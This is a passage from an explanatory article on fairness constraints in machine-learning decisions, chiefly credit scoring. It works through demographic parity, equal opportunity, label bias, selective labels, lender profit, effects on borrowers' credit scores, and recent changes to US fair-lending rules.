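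In one example, a model predicts high income from years of education. Men and women with the same education have the same fair chance of high income, but because of discrimination the model gives women scores 10% lower at every level. A threshold of 0.5 therefore selects only women whose fair chance is at least about 0.56. Every woman's score is too low by the same proportion, so women are still ranked correctly among themselves, and lowering their threshold to 0.45 fully corrects the decisions.

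If the records instead understate only the women who have taken a career break, these women rank below other women with a lower fair chance. Correcting this requires a method that changes the ranking, because a single threshold for all women leaves the order as it is.

Nobody observes the fair chances, so a lender can't use the theorem alone to determine which of these situations it is in and needs outside evidence about how the records came about. Dwork and colleagues describe a form of affirmative action that assumes the first situation. It treats the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as comparable to the strongest members of the other group, on the view that unequal access to resources hides the disadvantaged group's potential, and it largely preserves comparisons within each group.

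Goethals and colleagues point out that the methods they tested reorder people without assuming any bias within groups, so these methods correct a misranking only by luck. They recommend changing the data or the training only where this improves the ranking within groups, and otherwise setting thresholds on the original scores, except that decision-makers who can't use group membership may have to accept a worse order. They also note that AUROC is computed from the recorded outcomes, so if those are biased, a lower AUROC does not prove that the order got worse.

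### A correction for the wrong students

An adjustment can also change predictions for the wrong people because the software selects the wrong group to help, as happened in tests by McConvey and colleagues. They could not run their six adjustments on the Ontario college's own system, so they used a stand-in model trained on the college's student records. They do not claim that the two make the same predictions. Before any adjustment, the stand-in predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students.

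One adjustment trained a substitute model on the student records and used it to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group. Where the change was large, it replaced the original prediction, but only for students in the group it treated as disadvantaged. The researchers' code defined this as the smaller group, which here was international students. The adjustment changed 706 of the 42,138 test predictions, all for international students. Their rate of positive predictions rose to 95.6%, which widened the gap with domestic students from 16 points to 20. The result was the same with 20 different random seeds.

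International students' TPR rose only from 98.1% to 99.0%, while their false-positive rate rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. These published rates imply that about four-fifths of the 706 international students moved by the adjustment went on to withdraw, fail or transfer, and advisers would no longer contact them. About four-fifths of all the international students flagged by the model had the same outcome, so the adjustment did no better than choosing among them at random.

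McConvey and colleagues then redefined the disadvantaged group as the one with the lower rate of positive predictions. A different adjustment, which relabels students with scores near the threshold and had made the same mistake, now narrowed the gap from 16.1 points to 8.6. It also raised the false-positive rate among domestic students from 43.8% to 49.9%, which hid more struggling students from advisers. The adjustment that had changed 706 predictions now changed none, because other parts of its code were also written to help the smaller group. McConvey and colleagues do not claim that the new definition is the fair one, since a low rate of positive predictions isn't enough to tell why a group is struggling or what help it needs.

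Only one of the six adjustments came close to parity. It gave each group its own threshold, with a target of 50% positive predictions. The TPR fell from 92.1% to 62.9% for domestic students and from 98.1% to 50.0% for international students, and the false-positive rates fell to 16.4% and 8.7%. The model would have missed far fewer struggling students, but it would have flagged about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

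## When the recorded outcomes are wrong or missing

If the recorded outcomes for one group are wrong in particular ways, demographic parity reduces accuracy less than it appears to. Even a lender that cares only about accuracy may then have a reason to adopt parity, but it can rarely tell from the records alone whether they are wrong in those ways.

### The same decisions, judged by corrected records

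Outcomes that are systematically wrong for one group are an example of label bias. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case from American health care, where an algorithm used patients' health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were on average sicker than white patients whom the algorithm rated at the same risk level.

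Suppose the lender with four score bands similarly recorded a repayment rate of 40% in group B's 0.4 band when the true rate was 80%, perhaps because its branches wrote off late payers in group B who would have caught up. Group A's records are accurate. Under parity, the lender still approves that whole band and refuses 250 more people in group A.

| | Recorded, one threshold | Recorded, parity | True, one threshold | True, parity |
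|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR in group B | 68.8% | 88.8% | 57.3% | 90.6% |
| TNR in group B | 87.5% | 67.5% | 85.6% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy in group B | 80% | 76% | 72% | 84% |
| Accuracy in group A | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 73% | 76% | 77% |

According to the records, 120 of the 200 new borrowers in group B would default, but only 40 actually would, so the group's TNR falls by about 8 points instead of 20. The group has 480 good borrowers rather than the 400 implied by the records, and the single threshold approved only 275 of them. Parity therefore raises true accuracy slightly, although accuracy measured against the records falls by 7 points.

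The gain is small because parity corrects a mistake only in group B, by approving the 0.4 band. Refusing 250 people in group A is as wasteful as before, since 175 of them would repay. A lender that knew the true repayment rates would make the change in group B and leave group A's approvals unchanged, which gives an overall accuracy of 82% with approval rates of 80% in group A and 55% in group B.

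The size of the recording error also matters. If the 0.4 band really repaid 60% of the time, approving it would add 40 correct decisions in group B, but refusing applicants in group A would lose 100. True accuracy would fall from 78% to 75%. Parity raises accuracy here only if the band's true repayment rate is above 75%.

### When parity finds the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked when a learner trained on biased records under a fairness constraint finds the classifier that is most accurate on the true outcomes. They assume that this classifier approves the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in both, with its errors spread evenly, so the groups have equal true base rates. They also assume that the lender has unlimited data and that group A's records are accurate. In group B, some good borrowers are missing from the records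 or appear there as defaulters, and this is equally likely for every good borrower, whatever their features.

Their main theorem concerns equal opportunity. If good borrowers are lost or mislabelled at random, the best classifier still approves the same share of those that remain, so its TPRs are equal in the biased records too. Equal opportunity then leads to the best classifier under fairly mild conditions, for example whenever group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time.

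Blum and Stangl judged parity inadequate for both kinds of error, but for mislabelling that was too harsh. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, worked out exact conditions for parity under the same assumptions. If mislabelling is the only problem, parity finds the best classifier whenever

2rν(1 − δ) < 1 − 2δ

where r is group B's share of the population, ν is the share of its good borrowers whom the records list as defaulters, and δ is the best classifier's error rate.

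Suppose two groups of borrowers are the same size. In each, 80% of the top half by score would repay and 20% of the bottom half would, so the best classifier approves the top half and is wrong 20% of the time. Now suppose the records wrongly list half of group B's good borrowers as defaulters. Only 40% of group B's top half then appears to repay, so a lender without a parity constraint refuses everyone in group B. Its true accuracy is 80% in group A and 50% in group B.

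Under parity, the lender can refuse everyone in group B only if it refuses everyone in group A too. For every 100 people it approves from each group's top half, it expects 60 more correct decisions in group A than if it refused them and, according to the records, 20 fewer in group B. It therefore approves the top half of both groups, which is the best decision, and true accuracy rises from 65% to 80%. Accuracy measured against the records falls from 77.5% to 72.5%. By the formula, parity works in this case until the records mislabel 75% of group B's good borrowers. If group B were only a quarter of the population, parity would work at any level of mislabelling short of 100%.

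Enforcing parity can introduce errors when people are missing from the records. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, a perfect classifier would approve half of each group, but half of group B's good borrowers are missing from the records. Good borrowers then make up only a third of group B's records, so the perfect classifier appears to violate parity. A lender that enforces parity on these records has to approve bad risks in group B or refuse good borrowers in group A. Sharma and Deshpande's general theorem also allows for missing people, but its proof relies on each group's approval rate being the same with or without them, which is false in this example.

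Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if data is missing in a way that disadvantages only one group, a model that is right about the true population will still have a gap in approval rates on the distorted data. They suspect this kind of distortion in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where a fraud-detection system relied heavily on tips from the public. People may have reported foreign nationals more readily than Dutch citizens for the same conduct.

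### Could the groups really be equal?

These results depend mainly on the assumption that true base rates are equal across groups. Blum and Stangl accept that this may not be realistic everywhere, but they point to evidence that some crimes occur at similar rates in groups with very different arrest rates.

Favier and colleagues give a way to test whether two groups' true base rates could be equal. Like Blum and Stangl, they assume that mislabelling depends only on a person's group and true outcome. In the lender's records, 90% of group B's top band repays, so mislabelling can't have affected more than 10% of the group's good borrowers. The group has 400 recorded good borrowers, so it has at most 444 real ones, a true base rate of at most 44%. The same reasoning gives group A a true base rate of at least 67%. Mislabelling of this kind therefore couldn't have produced these records from two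 groups with equal base rates.

The worked example with the 80% repayment rate avoids this limit because all of its errors are in one band, and even then group B's true base rate is only 48%. The errors also put group B's bands in the wrong order, since the 0.4 band actually repays more often than the 0.7 band. This does no harm here only because the lender approves both.

The harm from label bias also varies by dataset. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed increasing shares of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative and measured the balanced accuracy of standard models. Changing a fifth of these outcomes moved balanced accuracy by at most 0.01 in either direction on both the Adult income data and records of US defendants. Changing all of them lowered logistic regression's balanced accuracy from 0.77 to 0.73 on the income data, where women were the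 disadvantaged group, and from 0.67 to 0.55 on the defendant data, where the groups were racial. Demographic parity may therefore have little to correct when mislabelling is mild.

### When the records are right

Past disadvantage can also lower a group's base rate even when the records are accurate. Suppose earlier lenders refused mortgages to group B's parents, so fewer people in the group have savings when they lose a job. The 0.4 band then does repay only 40% of the time, and parity does reduce accuracy.

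Someone might still support parity as a way to make up for the unjust history, but they can't argue that parity makes the lender's predictions more accurate. Of the 200 people who gain a loan, 120 end up with a default on their credit record.

If a lender charged group B higher interest than group A, the extra cost may have caused some of group B's defaults. The records would be accurate, but they would be poor evidence of how group B would repay on group A's terms.

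Favier and colleagues describe the disagreement as one about what a fair world looks like. In one fair world, the outcome is equally common in every group. In the other, which they call "We're All Equal", people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group, but features can differ between groups, so base rates can too. They prove that when the data are compatible with a given fair world and a given kind of distortion, many different distortions fit equally well, and each may imply different thresholds. The lender in the example would have the same records whether its 0.4 band repays 40% or 80% of the time, so it needs evidence from outside those records to tell which is true.

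### Evidence from invented applicants

In hiring, some of that evidence comes from audit studies, in which researchers send employers invented applications that are alike except for a trait such as age. Any average difference in employers' responses must come from that trait. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used one of these studies to test a common method for making training data fair.

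For the study, researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65, even though the résumés showed comparable skills and experience. Sariola and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network to imitate the employers' decisions. For the fairness method, they randomly deleted older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. This gives the training data parity but does not change the remaining labels.

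They then corrected the labels. A separate model estimated how much each applicant's chance of a callback depended on being young. Using those estimates, they changed some young applicants' callbacks to rejections and some older applicants' rejections to callbacks until the two groups' callback rates were equal. Their fairness measure was the false-positive rate among younger applicants minus the rate among older ones, so a positive figure means the model favours younger applicants.

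| Random forest | Labels used for testing | Gap in false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | Original | 3.8 points |
| Trained on data with equal callback rates | Original | −3.1 points |
| Trained on data with equal callback rates | Corrected | 4.2 points |
| Trained on corrected labels | Corrected | 1.7 points |

Equalising the callback rates appeared to remove the bias against older applicants, and even reverse it, when the models were tested against the original labels. The models still favoured young applicants when tested against the corrected labels. The gap for the neural network was 9.5 points, which is the disparity of about 10% that Sariola and colleagues highlight. Deleting records at random had equalised the overall callback rates but left callbacks for under-qualified young applicants and rejections for qualified older ones in the data.

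Blum and Stangl describe the same weakness in theory. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proposed giving some training examples more weight than others, assuming that the biased labels come from an underlying unbiased set. Blum and Stangl show that a simpler kind of reweighting, which matches group B's share of good outcomes to group A's, can fail completely. In their example, a quarter of each group has good outcomes, but the records list half of group B's good outcomes as bad and omit two-thirds of its truly bad ones. Group B's recorded share of good outcomes is still a quarter, so the method makes no correction.

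Sariola and colleagues also made the data less balanced, as real applicant pools often are. Speaking Spanish raised an applicant's chance of a callback, and in the audit it was unrelated to age. They resampled the data so that 90% of younger applicants and only 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. The neural network trained on equalised data then had a gap of 11 points against younger applicants when measured with the original labels, but 27 points against older applicants when measured with the corrected labels.

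These results are good evidence that a fairness check on biased labels can point in the wrong direction, but weaker evidence about the size of the true gap. The corrected labels are estimates, and the method that did best on them used the same correction in training. As printed, the algorithm picks the older applicants with the smallest estimated loss from their age, although the stated aim is to fix the labels most likely affected by age bias. The models predicted callbacks only a little better than chance, with an AUROC below 0.6, and the tests measured false-positive rates instead of approval rates. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants' true quality is unknown and that they tested only one dataset.

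Such an audit can also show whether a lender's approvals depend on an applicant's group, but not whether the lender's repayment records are right, because the audit's applicants are invented and never repay loans.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A second problem, called selective labels, is that real lenders see outcomes only for the people they approve. In group B, the single threshold approves 350 people, of whom 275 repay and 75 default. The lender has no outcomes for the 650 it refuses, so its estimates of TPR and TNR depend on what it assumes about them.

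| Refused people in group B who would have repaid | TPR | TNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| 125, as the scores imply | 68.8% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 205, if the 0.4 band really repays 80% of the time | 57.3% | 85.6% | 72% |
| All 650 | 29.7% | 0% | 27.5% |

Every row fits what the lender has observed, and the gap between the rows can be large in practice. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled the applications that Lending Club handled in 2012. Of these 390,644 applications, 337,277 (86%) were rejected, so they have no repayment outcome. The other 14% aren't directly comparable with them. For example, the file of rejected applications gives the amount requested, while the file of issued loans may give a smaller amount that the lender settled on.

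Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't involve outcomes, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves it out of its analysis for that reason. For measures that do need outcomes, the paper warns that a policy trained to look fair among accepted applicants can learn to hide the true disparity. TPR and TNR depend on outcomes, so a lender that adopts parity still has to estimate most of its effect on them.

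One way to handle the missing outcomes is to report a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers every set of missing outcomes consistent with the data to determine whether a model's balance of accuracy and fairness could be among the best attainable. The range reflects what the lender doesn't know, but as the table shows, it can be very wide without further assumptions.

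Credit scorers more often use reject inference, which uses the repayment behaviour of approved applicants to estimate how refused ones would have repaid. The usual assumption is that an approved and a refused applicant with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay. If loan officers also relied on something they didn't record, such as a worrying phone call, the estimate will be too high for the people they refused. If they refused good applicants out of prejudice, it will be too low. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind reject inference in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

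A model's agreement with past decisions also doesn't confirm that those decisions were right. *AI-BAAM* (2025) built a credit scorecard for small Malaysian businesses from approved applicants and then applied it to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them high risk, eight medium and none low. These ratings agree with the earlier rejections, but they aren't evidence that the applicants would have defaulted, because none of them received a loan.

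Another method gives more weight to the outcomes of approved applicants who had little chance of approval. If the lender approved one in ten applicants of a certain kind, the outcome of each approved applicant counts ten times. This works when loan officers make different decisions about similar people. It fails under a strict threshold, because the lender approves nobody below the threshold and so has no outcomes for them to weight.

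The lender can obtain the missing outcomes by approving a few randomly chosen people it would normally refuse. Among 20 people, a tenth of group B's 0.4 band, about 8 would repay if the true rate is 40% and about 16 if it is 80%. A sample of that size would usually distinguish the two rates, and about 12 people would default if the records were right. Adopting parity would let the lender see outcomes for the whole band, with about 120 defaults if the records were right, but it would stop seeing outcomes for the 250 people it newly refuses in group A.

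Random approvals show what happens to people the lender would have refused, but they don't correct how it records outcomes. If its branches keep writing off group B's late payers too early, many of the 16 good borrowers in the sample will also be recorded as defaulters. The lender would also need to apply the same definition of default to both groups.

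## Lending: the cost to the lender and to borrowers

Most of the worked examples so far counted all errors as equally bad. But lenders lose more on a default than they earn on a good loan, which makes parity more expensive for them and changes which applicants parity affects.

### The break-even score

Suppose one default cancels the earnings from k good loans. Approving an applicant with score s then earns, on average, as much as s − k(1 − s) good loans. The break-even score is therefore s = k/(k + 1). *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, Philadelphia Fed, 2022) estimates that a typical portfolio of prime credit cards may need as many as six good accounts to make up for one default, and a subprime portfolio about three. The break-even score is about 86% for the prime portfolio and 75% for the subprime one, both well above the 50% threshold that maximises accuracy.

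The table applies these ratios to the lender with four score bands, which now maximises profit. Paired figures give group A first.

| | Default costs 1 good loan | Default costs 3 | Default costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even score | 50% | 75% | 86% |
| Approval rates without parity | 80% / 35% | 45% / 15% | 45% / 15% |
| Approval rate under parity | 55% | 35% | 15% |
| TPR without parity | 92.9% / 68.8% | 57.9% / 33.8% | 57.9% / 33.8% |
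| TPR under parity | 67.9% / 88.8% | 45% / 68.8% | 19.3% / 33.8% |
| Profit without parity, in good loans | 700 | 360 | 180 |
| Profit under parity | 560 | 260 | 90 |
| Share of profit kept | 80% | 72% | 50% |

If a default costs as much as three good loans earn, the lender first approves the 200 people in group B's 0.7 band, losing 0.2 of a good loan's earnings on each. This leaves a gap of 100 people. Approving someone in group B's 0.4 band would lose 1.4 times a good loan's earnings, while refusing someone in group A's 0.9 band gives up only 0.6, so the lender refuses 100 people in group A to close the gap.

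If a default loses as much as six good loans earn, lending to even the 0.7 band loses 1.1 per person, while refusing someone in group A's 0.9 band gives up 0.3. The lender therefore refuses 300 more people in group A, 270 of whom would repay, and approves nobody new in group B. The more a default costs, the more a profit-maximising lender will reach parity by levelling down.

The lender's profit also depends on which version of parity a regulator requires. If the lender had to approve 55% of each group, the rate that maximises accuracy, it would earn 20 instead of 260 when a default costs as much as three good loans earn, and lose 790 when a default costs as much as six earn.

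### Profit under each rule

The best-known measurement on real credit scores is a 2016 case study by Hardt and colleagues, who used 301,536 American TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003. These scores come from a FICO model and range from 300 to 850. The study counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. According to *Demo*, a guide to the open-source fairness toolkit Responsibly, the data come from a Federal Reserve report to Congress, and the race information is what people had told the Social Security Administration.

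The groups' scores differed widely. On the Federal Reserve's rescaled range of 0 to 100, 7.9% of Black people scored 2 or less, compared with 3.5% of Hispanic, 1.8% of white and 1.3% of Asian people. About 1.1% of white and Asian people scored above 98, but 0.1% of Black people did. Default rates also differed slightly between groups at the same score. At a score of 98, 1.8% of Black people and 1.0% of white people defaulted.

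Hardt and colleagues assumed a lender that breaks even at a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans. At that score 18% of people default on some account, so one default loses as much as about 4.6 good loans earn (82/18). They found the most profitable thresholds under five rules.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
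| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Ignoring race reduced the lender's profit by less than 1%, while parity reduced it by 30%. The study charts the thresholds by race but doesn't list their values. The profit-maximising rule sets each group's threshold at the score where 82% of that group's members repay. Parity sets each threshold at the same percentile of its own group's scores, so groups with lower scores get lower thresholds. Within every race, the equal-opportunity threshold and the average equalised-odds threshold both lie between the profit-maximising and parity thresholds.

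With one threshold for everyone, or with the most profitable threshold for each race, Black people who would repay were much less likely to qualify than other good payers. Demographic parity reversed this, as it did for group B in the worked example, and Black good payers became the most likely to qualify.

These results are more reliable for ranking the rules than for estimating their costs. The scores are more than twenty years old and predate the 2008 financial crisis. Hardt and colleagues also chose default on any account as the outcome, partly because its higher rate makes the differences between the rules easier to see. They estimate that an individual new loan at a score of 620 has about a 2% chance of default. For a lender that breaks even at that score, each default would wipe out the earnings from 49 good loans, a very different business from the one they modelled.

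Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, ran a broader test on seven datasets, with between 1,000 and 307,511 applicants and default rates from 4% to 33%. They divided applicants into those under 25 and everyone older. They compared eight fairness methods with an unconstrained model and measured profit per euro lent. Six of the methods narrowed the gap in approval rates between the age groups. The table gives the average change each of the six made.

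| Method | Profit | Gap in approval rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resamples the training data to balance outcomes across groups | −23% | −66% | −61% |
| Edits features to weaken their link with age | −11% | −5% | −5% |
| Penalises any link between predictions and age in training | −4% | −12% | −9% |
| Trains against an adversary that predicts age | −14% | −9% | −3% |
| Reverses uncertain decisions in favour of the worse-treated group | −31% | −75% | −75% |
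| Adjusts finished scores for equalised odds | −60% | −26% | +11% |

The other two methods reduced profit and widened both gaps. Profit fell by an average of 22% across all eight methods. The methods that narrowed the approval gap most were among those that reduced profit most, and the one that reduced profit least hardly narrowed the gap.

The last row uses Hardt and colleagues' own method but seems to contradict their 2016 study. On their data the method kept 80% of profit, whereas here it lost 60% and made the error rates less equal. Small samples are a likely reason, because the method learns its adjustments from held-out applicants, and in the smallest dataset each held-out set had only about 23 people under 25.

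The two studies also define profit differently. Kozodoi and colleagues assumed that a good loan earns 26.64% of the amount lent, and that after a default the lender loses nothing 55% of the time, everything 10% of the time, and a random share otherwise. The average loss is 27.5% of the loan, so a default costs about as much as one good loan earns, instead of 4.6 times as much. Their printed formula also subtracts the interest the lender misses on each good applicant it refuses. Both choices make extra approvals look cheaper. If defaults had cost more relative to what good loans earn, any method that reaches parity by approving more risky applicants would have lost more.

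Across the seven datasets, a lender could achieve partial fairness, with a gap in error rates below 20 points, by giving up an average of 4.9% of its profit. Closing the gap completely took more than 35%. As in the four-band example, the cost rises as the gap narrows. The 4.9% is probably a little optimistic, since it comes from the best test-data results among many runs, some of which will have done well by chance. A gap of just under 20 points is also still fairly large.

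In the same data, the gap in approval rates and the gap in error rates had a rank correlation of 0.95. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that a lender needs to track only one of the two gaps, and that this result contradicts the theory that fairness criteria cannot be met together. But that theory concerns exact equality, which most of their methods did not come close to achieving.

Their measure of the error-rate gap also makes a high correlation likely. It adds the gap in TPR to the gap in false-positive rates, takes the absolute value, and halves it. If young applicants had a TPR ten points higher than older applicants and a false-positive rate ten points lower, the two gaps would cancel and the measure would be zero. When base rates are equal, the approval gap is a weighted sum of the same two gaps, so the two measures are closely related.

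### Equal chances for good borrowers

In the 2016 study, equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what parity cost. It also cost much less than equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues explain that scores predicted default best for white applicants, and equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy. Equalised odds forces the lender to classify every group as poorly as the group for which it predicts default least accurately.

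They also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a better incentive. A lender that only maximises profit may not bother to learn how to recognise good borrowers in a small group, and so refuses them loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of good borrowers in each group, so it loses money when its predictions are poor and gains by improving them. Demographic parity gives a weaker incentive, because even a perfect model must make errors to satisfy it when base rates differ.

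Meursault and colleagues tested a similar idea on credit records from 2000 to 2021, randomly sampled from a panel that covers 5% of Americans with a credit file. They grouped people by neighbourhood income. A census tract, a small statistical area, counted as lower-income if its median income was below 80% of the median for its metropolitan area, or for the state if it was outside one. They predicted whether someone would fall 90 days behind on any account within two years, and assumed that the loss from one default equals the profit from four good loans.

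With one threshold for everyone, good borrowers in lower-income tracts had an 85% chance of approval, compared with 91% elsewhere. The researchers lowered the threshold for lower-income tracts until the true-positive rates matched, and left the threshold for other tracts unchanged. Nobody lost a loan, so this was levelling up. With their better model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, closing the gap cost about 0.6% of simulated profit.

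They suggest that a lender pair the change with a better model. Moving from logistic regression with one threshold to XGBoost with two closed a TPR gap of 7 points and raised simulated profit from just below 990 to just below 995, on a scale where 1,000 is the maximum. Fairness still had a cost, because the lender would have earned the full 1,000 by adopting XGBoost alone.

The lower threshold helped some people and harmed others in the same tracts. The share of people there who were approved and repaid rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, while the share who were approved and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. These figures don't fit the reported loss of profit. If four good loans offset one default, the 9.6-point rise in good loans more than covers the 1.8-point rise in defaults, so profit should have increased. The cost of closing the gap was probably small, but it is somewhat unclear from the study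 how small.

The study also provides little evidence about the cost of parity, since it equalised TPR and let approval rates differ. Parity would require an even lower threshold for people in lower-income tracts if, as seems likely, they default more often. The researchers had credit-bureau records for everyone in their sample, but to use these in place of unobserved loan outcomes, they had to assume that people would treat a new loan as they treated their existing accounts.

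### When a loan lowers the borrower's score

Kozodoi and colleagues recommend equalised odds over parity for lending, mainly because they think a default can hurt a borrower more than being refused a loan they could have repaid. If one group repays less often, equal approval rates give that group more defaults and may widen the financial gap that parity is supposed to narrow.

They also considered and rejected a rule that requires the same repayment rate among approved borrowers in each group. Models tend to nearly satisfy that rule without any constraint, and a lender can satisfy it while refusing far more of one group's good borrowers than the other's.

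Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, turned the worry about defaults into a model. A borrower who repays gains credit-score points and a borrower who defaults loses points, while the score of anyone refused stays the same. A group's average score then changes by

Σ (share of the group with score s) · (chance of approval at s) · (expected change at s)

where the sum runs over all scores. In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. The expected change for someone with repayment chance s is therefore 75s − 150(1 − s), which is positive only when s is above two-thirds.

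The four-band example shows what happens to group B's average as the lender approves more of the group, starting from the highest scores.

| Approval rate in group B | Last people approved | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | The 0.9 band | +7.9 |
| 35% | The 0.7 band | +9.4 |
| 55% | The 0.4 band | −2.6 |
| 80% | 250 people from the 0.1 band | −34.5 |

A lender that loses the profit from three good loans on each default would approve only 15% of group B without a constraint. Parity raises this to 35%, the rate at which the group's average score gains most. If parity pushed the rate above 37.5%, the average score would gain less than it would without parity, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Above about 50.6%, the average score would fall, which they call active harm. Parity that maximises accuracy would cause active harm, because its approval rate is 55%.

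Parity can help because lenders are usually more cautious than is best for borrowers. A lender loses the amount it lent if the borrower defaults but earns only the interest if the loan is repaid, so it refuses some people whom a loan would help on average. In the example, these are the people in the 0.7 band. Liu and colleagues prove that when lenders are more cautious in this way, a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, though it may forgo much of the possible gain. Parity does better when it extends lending into that band and stops before reaching people who will probably default.

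The size of the disadvantaged group affects whether demographic parity harms it. If the group is small, the lender sets the shared approval rate close to the rate it would choose for the larger group. If that rate is too high for the smaller group, parity lowers its average score. For some intermediate sizes, parity is sure to leave the disadvantaged group with a higher average score than profit maximisation would.

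No rule is better in every case. If a profit-maximising lender would approve a larger share of the other group, parity never gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than that lender would. Equal opportunity can give it fewer when it already has the higher TPR despite its lower approval rate. But when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape and one is shifted lower, at some population sizes parity lowers the disadvantaged group's average score while equal opportunity raises it.

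Liu and colleagues then ran the model on the 2003 credit scores, with Black people as 18% of the population and white people as 82%. Parity lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the lender the profit from four good loans, but not when it cost the profit from ten. Equal opportunity and plain profit maximisation never lowered it. A higher cost of default protected borrowers because it makes the lender approve fewer people in both groups, which lowers the shared approval rate under parity. The same happens with the four-band lender, whose shared approval rate is 55%, 35% or 15% when a default costs the profit from one, three or six good loans.

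The simulation probably exaggerates the harm at four to one, because it uses people's chance of avoiding default on any account as their chance of repaying the new loan. Borrowers default on new loans much less often, so more of the extra borrowers would repay than the simulation predicts.

Parity is also more likely to help a group whose scores the lender underestimates. The lender then lends to too few of the group's members, with or without a parity requirement. Its lending rate is further below the group's true peak, so parity can raise lending by more before it does harm.

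Liu and colleagues also describe a more direct rule, which raises the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible without losing more than a set amount of profit. In the four-band example with a cost of three, the lender would approve 35% of group B, as under parity, and leave group A's approval rate at 45%. Group B's average would rise by the same 9.4 points as under parity, but the lender would keep 320 of its 360 units of profit instead of 260, and 90 more good borrowers in group A would get loans. The rule needs a reliable forecast of how loans change scores, and the approval rates would still differ by ten points.

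The model covers only one round of lending, so it can't show whether a group's gains or losses build up. It tracks average scores, which can rise while many individuals default. It assumes that being refused a loan has no effect on a person's score, and it leaves out the harm of missing a chance to buy a car or start a business unless someone adds it. It also leaves out any benefits of a loan that a credit score does not record. The 75-point gain for repayment and the 150-point loss for default are assumptions. With a smaller penalty for default, the break-even chance of repayment would be lower than two-thirds, and parity would be harmful less often.

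### What US law allows

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to reach parity, but it is also the most exposed to legal challenge in American lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds, and the Fair Housing Act adds protections for home loans. Meursault and colleagues explain that these laws generally forbid lenders to favour any group at any point in a lending decision, even a group that lenders have discriminated against in the past. A lower score threshold for Black applicants would favour them in this way.

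The law is less clear on thresholds set by neighbourhood. Living in a lower-income area is not a protected characteristic, but it can be correlated with race, and the researchers leave open whether their own proposal would be legal. They suggested it might be allowed as a special purpose credit programme, an exception in the 1974 Act for lending to people who would otherwise be unlikely to get credit or would get it on worse terms. Under the rules in 2022, such a programme could consider race, but the lender had to show a need for it and write a plan that named its intended beneficiaries, lending standards and duration.

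The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, has since narrowed that route. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) lists three changes to Regulation B, the main rule. The regulation now prohibits certain types of special purpose credit programme, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and ends disparate-impact liability, which barred lenders from using a policy that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents plaintiffs against the CFPB, so this description comes from one side of the dispute.

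In June 2026 the CFPB also withdrew its 2020 guidance on how to set up special purpose programmes (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026). The agency called the guidance "now outdated" after its rule change (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, joining other federal agencies (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

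Two lawsuits challenge the new Regulation B. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed theirs on 29 October 2026 in the federal court for Massachusetts, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second. They want the court to stop all three changes. Rouzer argues that the old protections are still necessary because mortgage lenders deny applicants of colour more often than white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes.

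These changes remove the part of federal lending rules closest to demographic parity. Like its counterpart in employment law, that part never required equal approval rates. Federal law still bans treating applicants differently by race, so a lender that sets thresholds by race to equalise approval rates risks breaking it.

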